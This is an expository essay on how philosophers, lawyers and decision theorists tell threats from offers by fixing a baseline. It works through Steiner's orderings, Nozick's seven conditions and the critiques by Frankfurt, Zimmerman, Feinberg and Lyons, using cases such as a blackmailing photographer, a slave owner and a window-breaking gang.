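# Telling Threats from Offers: The Choice of Baseline in Ethics, Law and Decision Theory

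## What a threat, an offer and a baseline are

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply with a demand. An offer is a proposal to make someone better off if they accept. Philosophers use the distinction to say when one person coerces another, since many of them hold that threats can coerce and offers cannot. Lawyers encounter it in blackmail cases and in disputes over contracts signed under pressure. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) observes that in both areas legal doctrine sometimes condemns a threat to do something lawful and sometimes permits it. Economists need the distinction to describe bargaining, and decision theorists need it to work out which demands an agent should give in to.

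To say that a proposal makes its recipient "worse off" or "better off" is to compare their situation under the proposal with a hypothetical one. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that nobody can identify a threat without first specifying that hypothetical situation. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay started the modern debate, called it the baseline.

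The baseline is often obvious. A passer-by who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so a robber who says he will harm her for keeping it is threatening her. But the words alone don't settle whether a proposal is a threat. *Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a back-alley robber and a pharmaceutical company that both say "your money or your life." The company's customer is already ill, and if she doesn't buy the drug, she is no worse off than she was before the proposal. The robber's victim was fine until he turned up. Both face the same choice, but they differ in how they would have fared, or should have fared, without the proposal.

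### The parts of a proposal

A proposal has a proposer, a recipient and a demand, and it takes the form "if you do A, I will do X; if you do not, I will do Y." In *Coercive Offers*, the philosopher Robert Stevens (1988) has the proposer say that he "will be responsible for" one state of affairs or another, because people also bring things about by doing nothing. An owner who never waters a pot plant, for example, may be responsible for its death. So a parent who proposes to withhold pocket money is making a proposal in this sense, as is a man who threatens to shoot.

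Calling a threat a "proposal" is a little odd, because a proposal is ordinarily something the recipient may freely turn down, and few people would describe a mugging that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* acknowledge this, but explain that theorists use one word for threats and offers to bring out that both work by changing what the recipient stands to gain or lose from an action. "Threat" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It excludes "I'm going to kill you" said with no demand attached, because the hearer has nothing to accept or refuse.

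Three letters are enough to describe most proposals. All of them measure how good an outcome is for the recipient, by her own lights:

- a is the value to her of accepting, given the proposal;
- b is the value to her of refusing, given the proposal;
- n is the value to her of the baseline.

The notation comes from Stevens's account of an earlier theory by the political philosopher Hillel Steiner. Steiner took n to be the course of events the recipient would have faced if the proposer had said nothing. Other writers define n differently, for example as the treatment the proposer morally owes the recipient. The notation works the same way under any of these definitions.

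### Steiner's orderings and Stevens's correction

Steiner sorted proposals by the order in which the three values fall. As Stevens reports them, the orderings are:

| Kind of proposal | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Offer | a > b = n |
| Threat | n > a > b |
| Throffer | a > n > b |

The robber's victim would like best to walk on with her wallet (n), next best to lose the wallet (a), and least of all to die (b), which is the ordering for a threat. For the patient, dying is both the baseline and the result of refusing, and buying the drug beats it, so she has an offer. "Throffer" is Steiner's own coinage, for a proposal that mixes the two. His example is a man who will pay £100 for a killing and will kill the recipient if she doesn't carry it out. (Whoever would not kill for £100 may doubt that a is really above n here. The example assumes that the recipient would.)

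Steiner also held that the pressure on the recipient depends only on the distance between a and b. A large enough offer can therefore exert as much pressure as a threat. The recipient can ignore the baseline, n, when deciding what to do, and needs it only to identify what kind of proposal she has received.

Stevens found a simple fault in the orderings. Suppose a man offers a woman a handful of ordinary beans for her cow. She would rather keep the cow, so she ranks b above a. Steiner's ordering for offers requires a to be above b, which implies that the man hasn't made an offer, when he has clearly made a bad one. Threats can fail Steiner's test in the same way. A man who demands money and promises a tongue-lashing to anyone who refuses is making a threat, even though most people would keep their money and put up with the abuse. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore doesn't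 depend on whether it is worth accepting.

Stevens traces the problem to n being a single value for a whole course of events, so it can't show how the proposal changed each of the recipient's two options. Stevens replaces n with two values, c and d. If nobody had proposed anything, doing A would have been worth c to her, and not doing A would have been worth d. Then a can be compared with c, and b with d. An offer makes one option better than it would have been and leaves the other unchanged, a threat makes one worse and leaves the other unchanged, and a throffer makes one better and the other worse. This test correctly classifies the beans proposal as an offer, because trading the cow for beans is at least better than giving it away for nothing, and keeping the cow is as good as before.

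A shorter fix is to keep Steiner's three letters and compare b with the baseline first. If refusing leaves the recipient at the baseline, the proposal is an offer, however bad accepting would be. If refusing leaves her below the baseline, it is a threat, or a throffer if accepting would also leave her above the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses much the same test, comparing the less welcome half of the proposal with the baseline, and so classifies throffers as threats.

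The two repairs sometimes classify a proposal differently. Stevens counts "accept my beans for your cow, or I will kill you" as a throffer, since the beans are a small improvement on losing the cow for nothing. By the shorter test it is a plain threat, because both accepting and refusing leave the woman worse off than if the man had stayed away. That seems the more natural description, but the tests differ only on whether the beans count as an offer, since on both of them refusing leaves her worse off than the baseline.

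### Credibility, warnings and policies

A threat is credible when the recipient has reason to believe that the proposer would carry it out after a refusal. Credibility can be hard to establish because carrying out a threat often hurts the person who made it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes proposers who have no incentive to carry out the threatened act either before or after a refusal. They must therefore commit themselves in advance, for instance by staking their reputation on it or signing a contract with a third party. A man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window is not believable without some such commitment.

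A warning, by contrast, states what the speaker would do anyway if the recipient does not act. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggests the word for cases such as a landowner telling a trespasser that he will call the police. The landowner would want to call them in any event. He would not want to shoot the trespasser, so a promise to shoot is a threat. People also warn each other about third parties. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, the philosopher Scott Anderson imagines someone telling a man that a bully plans to beat him up if he does a certain thing. The warning may put a good deal of pressure on the man, but unlike a threat, it does not create the danger it reports.

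The recipient of a threat can also prepare in advance. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock. A robber who reads the sign has nothing to gain from threatening the driver. In effect, the sign announces a policy, a rule that fixes in advance how an agent responds to every situation, including every demand. The robber has to see it before he commits himself, because refusing doesn't help after that. But the sign isn't strictly necessary. If the robber can work out that drivers of these trucks never open up, he will leave them alone without any message from them. He might rely on what other robbers have told him or, if the target is a computer program, read its code. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision procedure to judging that agent by its reputation, which is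 probably the most familiar way people respond to a policy they have only predicted.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes a researcher who has the source code of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and can use it to predict what the agent will do. The researcher has also written a virus that will crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent wires over $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only when quite sure of payment. If the code shows that the agent would pay, the researcher releases the virus and demands the money. If it shows that the agent would refuse, the researcher does nothing, and the agent may never learn that it was considered as a target. Even a researcher indifferent to risk would need to be more than 60 per cent sure of payment, because the threat gains $100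 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. A prediction can therefore determine whether the agent receives a demand even when the prediction is well short of certain.

In that story the researcher does eventually send a message, but decision theorists also consider parties who never exchange one. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* describes a speculative form of cooperation between two agents who cannot communicate or affect each other, where each predicts what the other wants and does it. In an acausal demand, one agent would predict another's policy and act on that prediction to extract something. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) covers a less speculative case, in which each player's move is a program and each program can respond to the other's whole policy. This case is intermediate because the players exchange code before play begins.

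### One photograph, three cases

A single example can carry all of this. A photographer has a picture whose publication would cost its subject 100. He asks her for 30 to keep it to himself, and he will publish if she refuses. She believes him, and she is right to. His circumstances vary:

- In the SALE case he took the picture by chance, and a magazine will pay him 20 for it.
- In the COSTLY case he also took it by chance, but no magazine is paying, and publishing would cost him 5.
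- In the SOUGHT case a magazine will pay 20, but getting the picture cost him 25, and he spent that money only because subjects pay for silence.

The table measures his gains and losses against his position before he had the picture, and hers against a world in which nobody publishes it and she pays nothing.

| Case | Subject, if she pays (a) | Subject, if she refuses (b) | Photographer, if she pays | Photographer, if she refuses |
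|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALE | −30 | −100 | +30 | +20 |
| COSTLY | −30 | −100 | +30 | −5 |
| SOUGHT | −30 | −100 | +5 | −5 |

The photographer's figures differ from case to case, and even the two entries of −5 arise differently. In COSTLY he loses 5 by publishing, whereas in SOUGHT he is already down 25 before he speaks to her and gets 20 of it back by publishing.

None of this changes the subject's columns. In all three cases a is −30 and b is −100, so paying leaves her 70 better off than refusing. If she cares only about those two outcomes and takes his proposal as it stands, she should pay every time. But she can't tell from a and b whether she faces a threat or an offer, because only n differs between the two.

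If the baseline is no publication and no payment, n is 0 and the order is n > a > b, so the proposal is a threat. If the baseline is publication, n is −100 and the order is a > b = n, so the proposal is an offer to spare her most of a loss. If the baseline is an even chance of publication, n is −50 and the proposal is a throffer under Steiner's ordering, because paying leaves her better off than the baseline and refusing leaves her worse off.

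Stevens's four values give the same verdicts as Steiner's method when publication without the proposal would have been either certain or impossible. If the photographer would have kept quiet, not paying would have been worth 0 to her. The proposal lowers that to −100 and leaves paying at −30, so it is a threat. If he would have published, giving him 30 unasked would have left her at −130, poorer and still exposed. The proposal raises that to −30 and leaves refusing at −100, so it is an offer. Between these extremes, the two methods can differ. With a one-in-ten chance of publication, n is −10, which is still above a, so Steiner's method classes the proposal as a threat. Stevens's classes it as a throffer, because paying now removes a small risk that she would otherwise have run.

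Whether the proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the value of n, which we could set in several ways. We could ask what the photographer would have done if he had not made this proposal, or if nobody could ever sell silence. We could also ask what he owes her, or how she would have fared if he had known from the start that she never pays.

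## Nozick's account of coercion

Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" (also in his collection *Socratic Puzzles*) sets the baseline n at either what the recipient could have predicted without the proposal or what morality required. Where these differ, the recipient's preference decides between them. Nozick arrived at this rule while trying to define coercion, because his definition relied on the idea of a threat and therefore on a baseline.

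Nozick wanted to define coercion for what the definition might show about freedom, although coercing people is not the same as making them unfree. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a course handout on his essay, gives an example of each without the other. A man who doesn't know that he would be caught and punished for robbing a bank is unfree to rob it, but nobody has coerced him. A man who gives in to a bluff has been coerced, but he was free to do what he gave up because the bluffer could not have carried out the threat.

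### The seven conditions

Nozick started from an analysis he drew from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It gave five conditions for saying that P coerces Q into not doing A. Nozick reworded four of them and added two more. (A is now the act that P wants Q to give up, such as keeping a wallet, and not the act that P demands.) In his version, all of the following must hold:

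1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, or to have someone else bring it about, and knows that he is threatening this. A chance remark that happens to frighten Q isn't enough.
2. A is substantially less attractive to Q with that consequence than without it. This excludes threats too slight to matter.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes doing A worse for Q. This excludes people who had decided on the same thing purely for reasons of their own.
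4. Q does not do A. If Q defies the threat, P has only tried to coerce him.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely. This excludes a Q who holds back for unrelated reasons.
6. Q knows that P has threatened him. This excludes misunderstandings.
7. The consequence would leave Q worse off for having done A. This excludes consequences that only make A pointless.

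Hart and Honoré's version of condition 5 required only that P's words or deeds be part of Q's reason. But suppose Q isn't bothered by the threat, sees how upset P will be if Q goes ahead, and stops out of kindness. P's words are part of Q's reason, yet P hasn't coerced him. In a similar case from Kiener, a robbery victim thinks the gun is a fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber.

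Condition 7 comes from Nozick's example of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the person talking to him says another word. The talker now has a reason to stop, since nobody will hear him. But he is no worse off if he carries on than if he stops, so Nozick didn't count this as coercion.

Nozick may not have needed condition 6, according to the handout. In its example, a man hears "One more step, and you are dead!" The speaker means that he will shoot, but the man has noticed a rock hanging above him and takes the words as friendly advice. He stands still out of caution. Drawing on J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, the handout argues that a speaker succeeds in making a threat only when the hearer takes it as one, so condition 1 already covers the case.

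Condition 3 changed the most. Hart and Honoré required P to make the threat in order to stop Q from doing A, and threateners usually do. But suppose a robber has bet a friend that his victim will refuse to pay. He would rather she kept her money, but he will still shoot her if she does. If she pays, he has coerced her. The handout offers this as a more realistic version of Nozick's own example, in which social scientists make real threats as part of a study. Nozick therefore based the condition on why P chose the consequence rather than on what P wants Q to do.

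### The employer and the union

The new condition 3 also separates threats from what Nozick called non-threatening warnings. In his example, an employer announces before his workers vote on joining a union that he will close the business if the union wins.

Suppose an employer tells his workers that he will close the business if they vote to unionise. If he would rather run a unionised business than close, and commits himself to closing only because the prospect will frighten the workers, he is threatening them. He is also threatening them if he doesn't care whether the business stays open and chose closure to influence the vote. But if he would prefer closing to running a unionised business, and says so just to let the workers know, he is giving them a warning.

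The difficult case is an employer who would prefer to close if the union wins, and who tells the workers so because he hopes to change their votes. By the wording of condition 3, this is still a warning, because his wish to influence them is why he speaks but not why he would close. The handout compares him to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail, hoping to scare him into working, but who would fail him for bad work in any case. The handout says critics may not accept this, because the employer is applying pressure on purpose, just as a threatener does. But his workers would lose their jobs after a union victory even if he had said nothing, so his announcement at least lets them vote knowing it.

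Schelling's landowner, who would want to call the police on a trespasser anyway, comes out as giving a warning on Nozick's test too. The tests differ over the employer who doesn't care. He has no incentive to close and none to stay open, so asking what he would want to do gives no answer, while asking why he chose closure does. (Elhauge's rival test, which Elhauge compares with both, asks whether the act would have happened if nobody could have made a threat.)

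### The normal and expected course of events

Nozick's baseline is what would have followed from Q's act in the "normal and expected" course of events. He wrote that he meant "expected" to straddle "predicted" and "morally required." We expect rain in the first sense and expect people to keep their promises in the second. The two senses usually give the same baseline. As Kiener points out, strangers don't normally shoot people for keeping their wallets, and are also morally required not to.

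Nozick then describes cases in which the choice of baseline does matter. In one, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. Today he says that he will not beat him tomorrow if and only if the slave now performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave could have predicted, which is a beating, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is that the owner not beat him or own him at all.

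In another case, a supplier normally sells an addict his drugs for $20. One day the supplier says he will provide them only if the addict beats someone up. This is worse for the addict than what he could have predicted, but we can suppose that the supplier was morally required not to sell him drugs at all. Nozick contrasts this with a stranger who makes the same proposal after the police have arrested the usual supplier. The addict had no prospect of getting any drugs that day, so the stranger's proposal, though nasty, is an offer.

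In the third case, a man is drowning, and someone in a boat says he will rescue him only if he promises to pay $10,000. The boater is threatening not to save him if we expect people in boats to save drowning swimmers, but offering to save him if we expect the swimmer to drown.

Where the predicted and morally required courses diverge, Nozick's rule is to use whichever the recipient prefers. Applied to these cases, it gives:

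| Case | Predicted | Morally required | Recipient prefers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | A beating | No beating | No beating | Threat |
| Addict, usual supplier | Drugs for $20 | No drugs | Drugs for $20 | Threat |
| Addict, stranger | No drugs | No drugs | No conflict | Offer |
| Swimmer, if the boatman has a duty to rescue | Drowning | Free rescue | Free rescue | Threat |
| Swimmer, if he has no such duty | Drowning | Nothing better | No conflict | Offer |

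The swimmer needs two rows because the rule doesn't specify what morality requires. Lyons (1975), in *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers*, notes that a reader who believes in a duty to rescue for free will see the boatman's proposal as a threat, presumably even if the boatman would ordinarily have let the swimmer drown. But according to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, it isn't obvious that refusing an easy rescue violates anyone's rights. If it doesn't, the boatman can ask an exorbitant price without making a threat.

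Let p be the value to the recipient of the predicted course and m the value of the morally required one. Nozick's rule uses whichever course she prefers, so n = max(p, m). A proposal is a threat when b < n, which holds exactly when b < p or b < m. The rule therefore counts a proposal as a threat if refusing leaves the recipient worse off than she was going to be *or* worse off than she should have been. A proposal can be an offer only if refusing leaves her no worse off than she would have been on either course.

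The photographer who would lose 5 by publishing was going to keep the picture to himself, so his proposal is a threat whatever he owes its subject. Because the photographer with a magazine waiting was going to publish, he is making a threat only if he had a duty to the subject not to publish.

The rule classifies many proposals as threats because failing either comparison is enough. Tretyakov (2018), in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, mentions a butcher who raises the price of meat. His customers could have predicted the old price and would prefer it, so under this rule he seems to be threatening them. The handout on Nozick raises the same objection with bread as its example, and asks why the addict's supplier isn't simply changing the terms of his offer. According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), another handout from the course, Harry Frankfurt used a merchant's price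 rise as a reason to replace Nozick's baseline altogether.

A defender of Nozick could say that the pattern customers expect includes price rises. People who buy bread know that it will cost more some day, whereas an addict doesn't expect his supplier to start demanding that he beat people up. This defence works for the baker, but not for a neighbour who has lent out his ladder for free for ten years and now wants £5. Nozick's rule implies that the neighbour is threatening to withhold the ladder, which is an odd way to describe his request, even if the stakes are too small for coercion.

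### Choosing to be in the situation

Offers can be as hard to refuse as threats, and people who give in to either are doing what they prefer, given their options. To explain why only threats make them less free, Nozick says we should look at whether they would have chosen to have those options.

Nozick imagines a rational person who can resist the temptations she thinks she should resist. She would normally be willing to move from the situation before an offer to the situation after it, since she can always decline and be where she was. She would normally be unwilling to move from the situation before a threat to the one after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes explain the difference in terms of the proposal's two halves, the consequence of accepting and the consequence of refusing. Someone who receives an offer likely wants the promised reward to be available, and may not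 care about the consequence of refusing. Someone who receives a threat wishes there were no penalty for refusing.

A person who accepts an offer would have chosen both the act and the situation in which she performs it. A person who gives in to a threat chooses only the act, because someone else has changed her options against her wishes to get her to perform it. Nozick concludes that her choice is not fully her own, and so explains why threats reduce freedom and offers normally don't.

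Because Nozick says "normally", he can allow exceptions for people who don't trust themselves to resist temptation. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, may ask a friend to threaten her, and a recovering alcoholic may wish that nobody would offer him a drink.

The slave is a bigger problem. He is facing a beating tomorrow, and would presumably be glad to hear that he can avoid it. In a passage that Tretyakov quotes, the philosopher David Zimmerman says that the slave does prefer being spared for a disagreeable task to being beaten every day. He is unwilling to enter the situation only if he is coming from a life without beatings. The argument from willingness therefore can't pick the baseline by itself, because we have to know which situation the recipient is leaving before we can ask whether she would leave it. (Zimmerman calls the proposal an offer, but a coercive one, because the slave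 would much prefer a different starting point.)

The argument does give a reason to care about the recipient's preferences at all. If her freedom depends on whether she would have chosen her situation, it makes some sense to let her preference decide between two possible baselines.

### Lyons on preference

Kiener reports that Lyons thought Nozick had given too large a role to the recipient's subjective preference. Suppose two addicts hear the same words from the same supplier. One wants his usual drugs for $20. The other is trying to quit and would rather the supplier refused to sell to him, as morality requires. By Nozick's rule, the supplier threatens the first man and makes the second an offer, and he may not know which man he is threatening.

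This is less damaging than it looks. A man who wants the supplier to turn him away loses nothing he wanted when the supplier does so. Such people are also rarer than one might think, because wishing not to be an addict is different from wishing to go without drugs tonight. Zimmerman conflates the two when he describes the morally required course as one where the man "is not an addict." Morality requires only that the supplier not sell. Many addicts who regret starting would still much rather have the $20 deal than nothing, so on Nozick's account the supplier is still threatening them.

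Nozick also gives preference a fairly small role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes describe a theory by Michael Gorr that gives it a much larger one. Suppose Jones disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee. Gorr accepts that the proposal is coercive. Nozick doesn't have to, because Smith was going to watch television and had every right to. The two courses therefore agree, and Jones's preference would matter only if they differed.

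Lyons's formula, which Tretyakov quotes, avoids choosing a baseline. P's proposal to trade x for y is coercive if P knows that Q is "rationally reluctant" to make the trade, and Q knows either that he has a right to x on easier terms or that P would have given it to him on easier terms if the chance to trade had not arisen. The slave has a right not to be beaten that morning, without giving anything in return, and the addict would otherwise have got his drugs for $20, so both proposals are coercive. Nozick's rule gives the same verdicts because it also counts a proposal as coercive if it falls short of either standard.

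The formulas differ over what Q has to know. Lyons says that if Q wrongly believes he isn't entitled to easier terms, and P would not ordinarily have offered them, P may wrong Q without coercing him. That seems to cover a slave whose owner has convinced him that masters have a right to beat slaves. For Nozick, the slave still faces a threat because he would rather not be beaten. Nozick's answer seems better, since an owner shouldn't be able to turn a threat into something milder by teaching his slave a false moral theory. Nozick's rule would fail for a slave who had come to prefer the beatings, but so would Lyons's formula, since that slave wouldn't be reluctant to take them.

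Lyons also attacks the claim that no threat can leave its recipient better off. He imagines campaigners for a minimum wage who want to stop rich farm corporations from hiring workers at wages they can barely live on. The campaigners reason that because the wage offer is coercive, it can't be leaving the workers better off. The growers then automate, leaving the workers with no wages.

Nozick can agree with Lyons about the farm. A proposal can leave someone worse off than she should have been but better off than she was going to be, and the proposal made to the slave does both. When we call it a threat, we describe what the proposer is doing to her. To find out whether she would gain from a ban on such proposals, we have to ask what she would get instead on the predicted course.

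### Feinberg on the baselines

Joel Feinberg's objection in *Harm to Self* (1986) is more fundamental because it concerns the courses of events that the recipient is supposed to choose between. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a handout on the book, explains that Feinberg found two ways to work out what would have happened without the proposal. We can take away only the proposer's intervention, or we can take away the whole episode, including the proposer, and ask what would normally have happened.

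If we take away only the slave owner's proposal, the slave gets his usual beating, so the proposal is an offer. If we take away the owner and the whole regime of slavery, nobody beats him, so it is a threat. Neither comparison uses a moral judgment. The baseline also depends on how much we take away in the case of the photographer who spent 25 on getting a picture because subjects pay for silence. Without his proposal, he still has the picture and sells it to the magazine, but without the whole episode, there is no picture.

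Feinberg also tested a moral standard and concluded that none of the three standards was correct. When one gives the right verdict, he wrote, it does so "accidentally rather than necessarily." For Nozick's account, this means that "predicted" does not yet pick out a definite course of events, so the recipient can't compare the predicted course with the morally required one.

The obvious repair is to let the recipient choose among all three baselines. The slave owner's and the photographer's proposals then both count as threats, which is probably what most people would say. But every extra baseline gives a proposal another way to count as a threat. Suppose a supermarket honestly outcompeted a cheaper local shop years ago. Had the supermarket never existed, its customers would be paying less, so every price it charges them would count as a threat. A more cautious repair is to choose the baseline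 according to the purpose of the question, as Alan Wertheimer does, though this gives up Nozick's hope of a single rule.

The best defense of Nozick may be that Feinberg's own analysis doesn't remove the problem. On that analysis, a coercer actively closes the option of both refusing the demand *and* escaping the harm. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes add that Feinberg later weakened or dropped this condition.) The robber clearly closes that option, because his victim could have kept both her wallet and her life until he arrived. Whether the slave owner closes it depends on whether the slave could have skipped the task and avoided the beating beforehand. The slave couldn't have if we go by how the owner behaves on all other mornings, but he could have if we go by how the owner ought to behave.

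## Baselines taken from what was going to happen

A predictive baseline is what would happen without the proposal. It is attractive because people who disagree about rights can still agree about what a robber was going to do. But "what would have happened" can refer to more than one course of events, as Feinberg showed in his objection to Nozick.

Two cases with prices help to separate the possibilities. In the first, the only baker in a village raises the price of a loaf from 4 to 6. One customer values the loaf at 10, so her gain from buying it falls from 6 to 4. In the second, a gang breaks a shopkeeper's window every Friday for fun, which costs him 200 each time. One Thursday the gang says it will leave the window alone this week if he pays 50. Nozick's slave owner is the best-known example of this kind of routine abuser, but the gang's harm is easier to quantify.

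### Four comparisons

We could compare the proposal with the recipient's situation just before she hears it, meaning what she has and which options are open to her at that moment. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, describes a robbery victim this way, as someone who could keep both her money and her life and now can't. But this baseline leaves out whatever is about to happen. A drowning man is still alive when a boat reaches him, so a boatman who asks for a small fee and will otherwise row on would count as threatening him with death. To avoid this result, we have to include what the recipient's situation would lead to. Alan Wertheimer's "statistical test" does this by setting the baseline at the normal and predictable consequences of the recipient's present position, according to *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on his work.

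We could instead compare the proposal with what the recipient expected to happen. In a case from Stevens, a man tells a woman that he will kill her if and only if she does a certain thing. He means to threaten her, but she already believed that he would kill her whatever she did. Stevens concludes that he has made her a very welcome offer. But this baseline depends on beliefs that may be false, and that the proposer may even have planted. A gang could spread a rumour that it was going to break a shopkeeper's window, and then offer to leave it intact for a fee.

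The statistically normal course is what usually happens. To find it, we must choose a record: the gang's dealings with this shopkeeper, its dealings with everyone, or the behaviour of gangs in general. Sometimes there is no record. As Zimmerman points out, we can tell that a highwayman is threatening his victim without knowing how he has treated that victim before.

The last baseline is the same day with the proposal, the act it describes, or the proposer himself removed. We have to specify which, because removing the proposal and removing the proposer can give opposite verdicts, as in the slave case. We also need a causal account of what the proposer wanted and what he would have done instead.

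Predictions based on beliefs, on the record and on causes usually give the same answer. But suppose the gang has privately decided to stop breaking windows, then realises that the shopkeeper doesn't know this and demands 50 anyway, intending to break his window if he refuses. Going by his expectations or the gang's record, he was going to lose the window, so the demand is an offer. But it is a threat on the causal prediction, because his window would have been safe if the gang had demanded nothing. The causal answer seems right, since the demand created the danger he would be paying to avoid.

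### The merchant and the subtraction baseline

The baker's price rise, like the butcher's, is a threat on both the expected and the normal baseline. A customer who refuses to pay 6 gets no bread and is 6 worse off than she expected to be.

Harry Frankfurt rejected this result in *Coercion and moral responsibility* (1988), an essay first published in 1973. As the handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* explains, he thought a merchant who raises his prices is only making his customers a worse offer. Zimmerman agrees, at least where customers can get a better price from another seller. If a second baker still charged 4, a customer could refuse the first baker's price and be no worse off. This reasoning doesn't apply when a village has only one baker.

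Frankfurt's subtraction baseline is what would happen if the proposer did not intervene in the way he proposes. The baker proposes to hand over a loaf for 6. Without that exchange, the customer would have her money and no loaf, just as she would if she refused. The baseline therefore equals the outcome of refusing (b = n), and the baker is making an offer, whatever the old price was. Stevens concedes that this seems to be the correct verdict, even though his own four-value test classifies every price rise by a monopolist as a throffer.

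Stevens also argues that subtraction classifies some threats as offers and some offers as threats. In one case, a parent tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving. The intervention is paying the pocket money. Without it the child gets nothing, which is also what she gets for misbehaving, so the parent's proposal counts as an offer. In another, a magistrate tells an offender that he won't fine her if she pleads guilty. The intervention is the fine. Without it she pays nothing, so being fined for refusing to plead guilty would leave her below the baseline, and the magistrate's proposal counts as a threat.

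Frankfurt had seen the problem with withheld benefits. He held that withholding a benefit counts as a threat if three conditions are met: the recipient can't get it elsewhere, she needs it to prevent a serious loss of welfare, and the proposer demands something unfair or improper in return. The addict's usual supplier therefore threatens him by demanding that he beat someone up in exchange for drugs. Under subtraction alone, the demand would count as new terms of sale.

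Stevens accepts the condition about alternatives. *Coercion: Frankfurt* retells Frankfurt's illustration of it, in which a robbery victim owns magic seven-league boots and can leave instantly, so "your money or your life" is at most an ineffective threat. But Stevens rejects the other two conditions. Someone who owes a woman a million dollars and says he will pay only if she does him a favour is threatening her, even if she doesn't need the money. An employer who tells an embezzler to stop stealing or lose her job is threatening to fire her, even though he is asking nothing improper.

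The condition about price also changes the kind of theory Frankfurt has, because predicting what would have happened without a price can't show that the price is improper. Zimmerman objects that Frankfurt has made wronging the recipient a necessary part of coercing her, and borrows a counterexample from Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. He doesn't owe the college anything, and we can suppose that justice is on his side, but he is still making a coercive threat.

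### Why Zimmerman wants a non-moral baseline

Zimmerman's main concern was whether an employer coerces a worker whose only alternative to a bad job is starvation. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson had argued that workers without capital are coerced because they have no choice about selling their labour. Nozick disagreed, arguing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the worker chooses voluntarily as long as everyone else, including the employers, acted within their rights.

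If Nozick is right, we can't say whether the wage is coercive until we have decided whether employers are entitled to what they own. The dispute then depends on property rights, though both sides had thought it was about freedom. A socialist who calls wage labour coercive is trying to give a reason for thinking the system unjust. Under Nozick's definition, she has to prove the injustice first, and Zimmerman objects that "at that point who would care?", since the charge of coercion would add nothing to her case.

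Zimmerman admits that both sides might have been wrong about this, so he also argues from what makes coercion bad. Like Nozick, he starts from the fact that the highwayman's victim chooses to hand over the money but doesn't choose to be in that situation. A utilitarian can object that the highwayman frustrates the victim's desire to avoid that situation, and a Kantian can object that he uses the victim's preferences merely as a means to his own ends. Neither has to mention a prior right. If we say instead that the slave owner is charging for something he owes for free, we have identified a broken obligation, but according to Zimmerman we haven't explained what is wrong with coercion.

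He adds that Nozick needs two explanations, because some of Nozick's cases involve a breach of the moral baseline and others only a departure from the predicted one. This is his weakest argument, because someone who uses a moral baseline in every case needs only one explanation: the highwayman also has a duty not to shoot. His argument about wage labour is much stronger, though mainly where people disagree about the rights in question. Few people dispute who owns the wallet in a robbery, so putting ownership into the definition does little harm there.

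Gorr (1986), in *Toward A Theory of Coercion*, also denies that coercion is an essentially normative concept. One of his examples shows how to deal with a broken promise without mentioning the duty to keep it. A man takes $5,000 for a service, then refuses to perform it without another $5,000. Gorr says that by making the agreement, the man started a sequence of events that will leave the customer with neither her money nor the service unless he prevents it. The man is therefore threatening to bring about a harm, not just declining to help.

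A non-moral baseline can also make nearly everything coercive. The law professor Robert Hale argued in 1923 that property is a form of coercion, because owners can exclude everyone else with the state's help. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a recent blog post, objects that by the same logic a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it. Hale's baseline is a situation in which nobody could refuse the patient, so her refusal leaves him worse off. Frankfurt can avoid the conclusion that she coerces him, because his baseline subtracts only her help, which leaves the patient without a kidney, just as her refusal does.

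### The comparisons applied

The table applies each comparison to the baker, the gang and two of the photographers from earlier: the one with a magazine waiting (SALE) and the one who would lose money by publishing (COSTLY). The table assumes that nobody else has the picture and that each recipient knows what the proposer was going to do.

| Baseline | Price rise | Gang | SALE | COSTLY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
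| Situation just before | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| What the recipient expected | Threat | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| Statistically normal course | Threat | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| Proposal removed | Threat | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| Intervention removed (Frankfurt) | Offer | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Proposer removed | Offer | Threat | Threat | Threat |

The strict snapshot does not distinguish these cases. The three predictions agree here only because the recipients are well informed and the proposers are behaving as usual. If the subject in SALE had never heard of the photograph, she would have expected no publication, and on the expected baseline the photographer would be threatening her. If the subject in COSTLY wrongly believed that the photographer hated her enough to publish at a loss, then on the same baseline he would be making her an offer.

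Frankfurt's subtraction test gives the natural result for both the baker and the gang. It does less well with the photographers, because publishing is an intervention whether or not a magazine is paying for it. The subject in SALE was going to lose 100 and can now lose only 30, so she has reason to be glad that the photographer called, while the subject in COSTLY does not. We could preserve the distinction between the two cases by describing the SALE photographer's intervention as keeping the picture from the magazine, but the test doesn't determine which description to use.

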